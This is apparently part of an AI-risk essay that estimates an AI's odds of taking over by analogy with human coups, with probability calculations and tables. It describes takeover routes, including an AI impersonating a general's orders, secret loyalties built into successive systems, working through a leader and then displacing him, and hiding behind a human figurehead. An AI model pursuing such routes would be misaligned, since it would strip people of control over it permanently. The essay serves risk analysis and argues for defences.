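An AI may not have an insider's odds. An AI that drafts a general's orders has the same information as the general but lacks his recognised authority, unless it can pass off its own orders as his. An insider's coup is also often easier than an AI takeover, because it may replace only the leader.

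An AI's position could therefore be anything from a sergeant's to a defence minister's, depending far more on how much control people have given it than on its foresight. Developers and governments can influence that control directly, for instance by requiring human confirmation of military orders.

### Working through a human leader

An AI could also gain power by helping someone who already has some. *AI-Enabled Coups*, by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, warns of loyal AI workforces, AI systems with secret loyalties, and a few people gaining exclusive access to the most capable systems.

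Davidson told AXRP that established democracies have been robust against military coups but much less so against leaders who gradually remove the checks on their power, as in Hungary and Venezuela. AI could help such leaders by giving them better strategic advice than their opponents have and by replacing the officials, police and soldiers whose cooperation they now need.

The need for people's cooperation has limited past rulers. In Ghana, Davidson says, military rulers had to hand power back because so many parts of society were dissatisfied with their rule. A government with enough capable AIs might be able to replace the people who refused to cooperate. In the United States, soldiers strongly oppose breaking the law, but in Davidson's most extreme example, a robot army could legally follow only the president's orders.

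The report illustrates its argument with a fictional case set in 2030, in which the head of a US government AI project replaces his researchers with AIs that answer only to him. These AIs build loyalty to him into each new generation of systems, including the military's drones and tanks. When robots surround the White House, the generals can't countermand them. Years of ordinary-looking work have settled the outcome by then, so the success rate of overt attempts is little help in judging the main danger, which is that nobody notices the preparations.

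This would be a human takeover if the AIs stayed loyal. For it to become an AI takeover, the AIs would also have to displace the leader. Suppose the leader has the 77 percent success rate of past leaders who tried to stay in office beyond their limit. If the AIs then had an even chance of displacing him, their overall chance would be 0.77 × 0.5, or about 39 percent. If they had only an outsider's 29 percent chance, it would be about 22 percent.

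Both figures may be too high, because most of those leaders wanted only another term, and foreign sponsors have found it hard to control the leaders they installed. An AI might avoid that problem if it ran the army and managed the money. A leader who replaced his human supporters with AIs would also remove the people most likely to notice if the AIs stopped obeying him.

These possibilities, however, depend on more than good planning. An AI that planned only as well as people could still replace many office workers if it was cheap to copy, but replacing soldiers would also take large numbers of capable robots.

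### What a 10 to 50 percent chance means for everyone else

A takeover attempt with a 10 to 50 percent chance of success may look like a bad gamble to an AI with a lot to lose, but it would be one of the largest risks people have ever faced, because they would permanently lose control if it succeeded.

Carlsmith uses the term "global vulnerability condition" for a situation in which humans stay in control only because AIs choose not to seek power or because people succeed in limiting what the AIs can do. A non-trivial chance of a successful takeover is enough to create this condition, even if the AI has no easy path to power. Carlsmith thinks people are on course for such a condition and should notice how extreme that is.

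People who find the record reassuring can fairly reply that 10 to 50 percent is the chance of success once an attempt has begun. The overall risk is that figure multiplied by the chance of an attempt. If there were a 10 percent chance that any AI ever tried, the overall risk would be 1 to 5 percent, which is much lower but still far too high for most people to accept if the loss is permanent.

So deterrence matters a great deal even if it is imperfect. The historical success rates help estimate only the chance that an attempt succeeds, and there is no comparable record for estimating the chance that an AI makes one.

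### Many attempts and many steps

An AI may have only one attempt, but humans may face several AIs. If *n* independent attempts each have a chance *p* of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each of five independent attempts has a 10 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 percent. So a series of attempts can be a serious danger to the defenders even if the planner expects each one to fail.

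A takeover might also require several successes, such as seizing three major governments. If each of *k* independent seizures has a chance *q* of succeeding, the chance that all of them succeed is qᵏ. For three seizures at 50 percent each, this is 12.5 percent. If five AIs each made an independent bid of this kind, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.875⁵, or about 49 percent.

Real attempts are unlikely to be independent. Carlsmith points out that loyalty is highly correlated among copies of the same model and may also be correlated among models trained by similar methods at different companies. Suppose each of five AIs has a 20 percent chance of making an attempt, and an attempt has a 50 percent chance of success. Each AI then has a 10 percent chance of taking over, and if the AIs are independent, the chance that at least one takes over is again 41 percent. If they all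 have the same goals, so that either all five try or none does, the chance falls to 0.2 × (1 − 0.5⁵), or about 19 percent.

Correlation has the opposite effect on a chain of seizures. Suppose there is an even chance that defences are weak everywhere, and each seizure has an 80 percent chance of success if they are and a 20 percent chance otherwise. A single seizure still has a 50 percent chance overall, but the chance that all three succeed rises from 12.5 to 26 percent. A software flaw shared by many governments could create this kind of correlation.

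Both sides can also learn. If each of the five attempts has a 10 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 41 percent. If defenders halve the attackers' chances after each attempt, that figure falls to 18 percent, and it would stay below 19 percent however many attempts followed. But if AI capabilities improve faster than defences, and the chances rise from 10 to 15, 20, 25 and 30 percent, it rises to 68 percent.

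A chain of seizures would alert defenders in a similar way. If their precautions halved the chance of success after each seizure, three attempts would have chances of 50, 25 and 12.5 percent, and all three would succeed less than 2 percent of the time. Alternatively, seizing the first government might provide money, weapons and allies for the next attempt, as early victories did for Cortés. If the chances rose from 50 to 65 to 80 percent, all three would succeed 26 percent of the time.

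| Assumption | At least one of five attempts succeeds | All three seizures succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, with constant odds | 41% | 12.5% |
| Correlated | 19% | 26% |
| Defenders halve the odds each time | 18% | 1.6% |
| Attackers' odds improve each time | 68% | 26% |

The probabilities are invented, but the table shows that how the attempts are connected matters as much as the odds of each one. We can use human history to estimate the odds that a single seizure succeeds, but it is much less useful for predicting how quickly people would learn from a failed AI takeover or whether AIs from different companies would act together.

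### Is a coup in one state the right comparison?

A coup leader doesn't have to defeat neighbouring countries, and other governments usually deal with whoever controls the capital. But an AI seeking lasting control over humanity would have to overcome or outlast every state that could stop it. Baker and colleagues find coup activity in about 11 countries in an average year, but none of the coup leaders went on to control most of the world.

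An AI wouldn't need to seize all of the world's nearly 200 states, because a few countries have most of the advanced computer chips, factories and nuclear weapons. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that a country or company with a temporary technological lead could make its dominance permanent by exploiting sources of power that nobody else has used yet.

It also considers two countries on the same curve of economic growth, one ahead of the other. If the economy grows by 3 percent a year, a one-year lead makes a country only 3 percent richer than its rival. If AI accelerated growth until output doubled every year, the same lead would make it twice as rich. Seizing the leading state could then be worth much more than it was in the past.

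This is possible but speculative. Growth that fast has never happened, and rivals might copy the leader's technology or attack before the gap became too wide. Carlsmith also expects other AIs to exist when the first superintelligence appears, which would make it harder for a single system to dominate. This applies even more to an AI that plans no better than people. But the other AIs would provide no protection if they also turned against humans.

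Past coups also fall short of a permanent takeover. The 1973 coup in Chile ended 46 years of democratic rule, and *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* uses it to show how hard such a loss of control is to reverse. But General Augusto Pinochet lost a referendum in 1988 and gave up the presidency in 1990. An AI that replaced the subordinates a dictator depends on might rule for much longer, but until it replaced them, it would need their help as much as Pinochet did.

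The success rate of coups is therefore best treated as an estimate for one step of a takeover. If an AI had to take several states, we would need to multiply that rate by the chances of the other steps succeeding. If one state were enough, the rate might apply almost directly, but we would have to use the rate for the kind of plotter the AI most resembles, and it would cover only the first week.

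### Would people accept a machine as ruler?

In Singh's account, officers back the likely winner, which is safe only if the winner will look after them. An officer who backs a victorious general may get a promotion, but it is much less clear what he would get from a victorious AI.

This could matter a lot. The battalion commander in the earlier example joined the plotters if he thought they had more than a 60 percent chance. Suppose that being on the winning side is worth only 0.3 to him, instead of 1, if the winner is an AI. His preference for the government is still worth 0.2, so he joins if 0.3*p* is greater than (1 − *p*) + 0.2, which means that *p* must exceed 92 percent.

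The commander would join only if he were almost certain that the AI would win. That makes it much harder for an AI to start the rush of support that decides many coups. Foreign-backed rulers have often lost support for similar reasons.

An AI could get around this by hiding behind a human leader, so that officers believed they were choosing between two people. It could also settle for most officers doing nothing, since Davidson's 10 percent plan doesn't require the rest to join. If the decisive forces were machines, the opinions of human officers would matter much less.

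People's reactions might also vary more than this example assumes. Some might prefer an AI to a corrupt government, and others might fight an AI when they would have accepted a human usurper. People have never had to choose whether to obey a non-human ruler, so we can't infer from coup success rates how they would behave. The safest assumption is that an open AI takeover would face more resistance than a coup, and that a disguised one might not.

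### Adjusting the human success rates

The 29 percent success rate for officers outside the ruling circle is the closest starting point for an AI that holds no post and has a single attempt. The table lists reasons to adjust that rate. Some apply only to certain AIs, and some overlap, so we can't simply add them up.

| Adjustment | Direction | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Coup lists miss failed attempts | Lower | Strong, since rechecking the lists mostly adds failures |
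| Developers may discover the plot before any overt move | Lower | Strong for human plots, untested for careful AI plots |
| The AI has no soldiers or recognised authority | Lower | Strong, since position has a large effect on human coups |
| Control has to last and cover the world | Much lower | Strong that this is harder, weak on how much |
| Bystanders have to accept a non-human ruler | Lower if the AI acts openly | Weak, since there are no past cases |
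| A long plan has to work the first time | Lower | Moderate, from software tasks without an opponent |
| The AI holds a trusted post in a government or company | Higher | Strong for human insiders, weak for AIs |
| Copies of the AI replace human accomplices | Higher | Weak to moderate, with one large incident |
| The AI works through a sitting leader | Higher for the first step, uncertain after that | Moderate for the leader's success, weak for the AI displacing him |
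| The AI controls an automated army | Much higher | Weak, since this relies mainly on argument |
| The AI expects replacement and accepts poor odds | Lower per attempt, but more attempts | Moderate for human plotters, weak for AIs |
| Several AIs make attempts | Higher chance that at least one succeeds | Strong if the attempts are independent, which is doubtful |
| Defenders learn from failures | Lower for later attempts | Weak, since AI capabilities may improve faster than defences |
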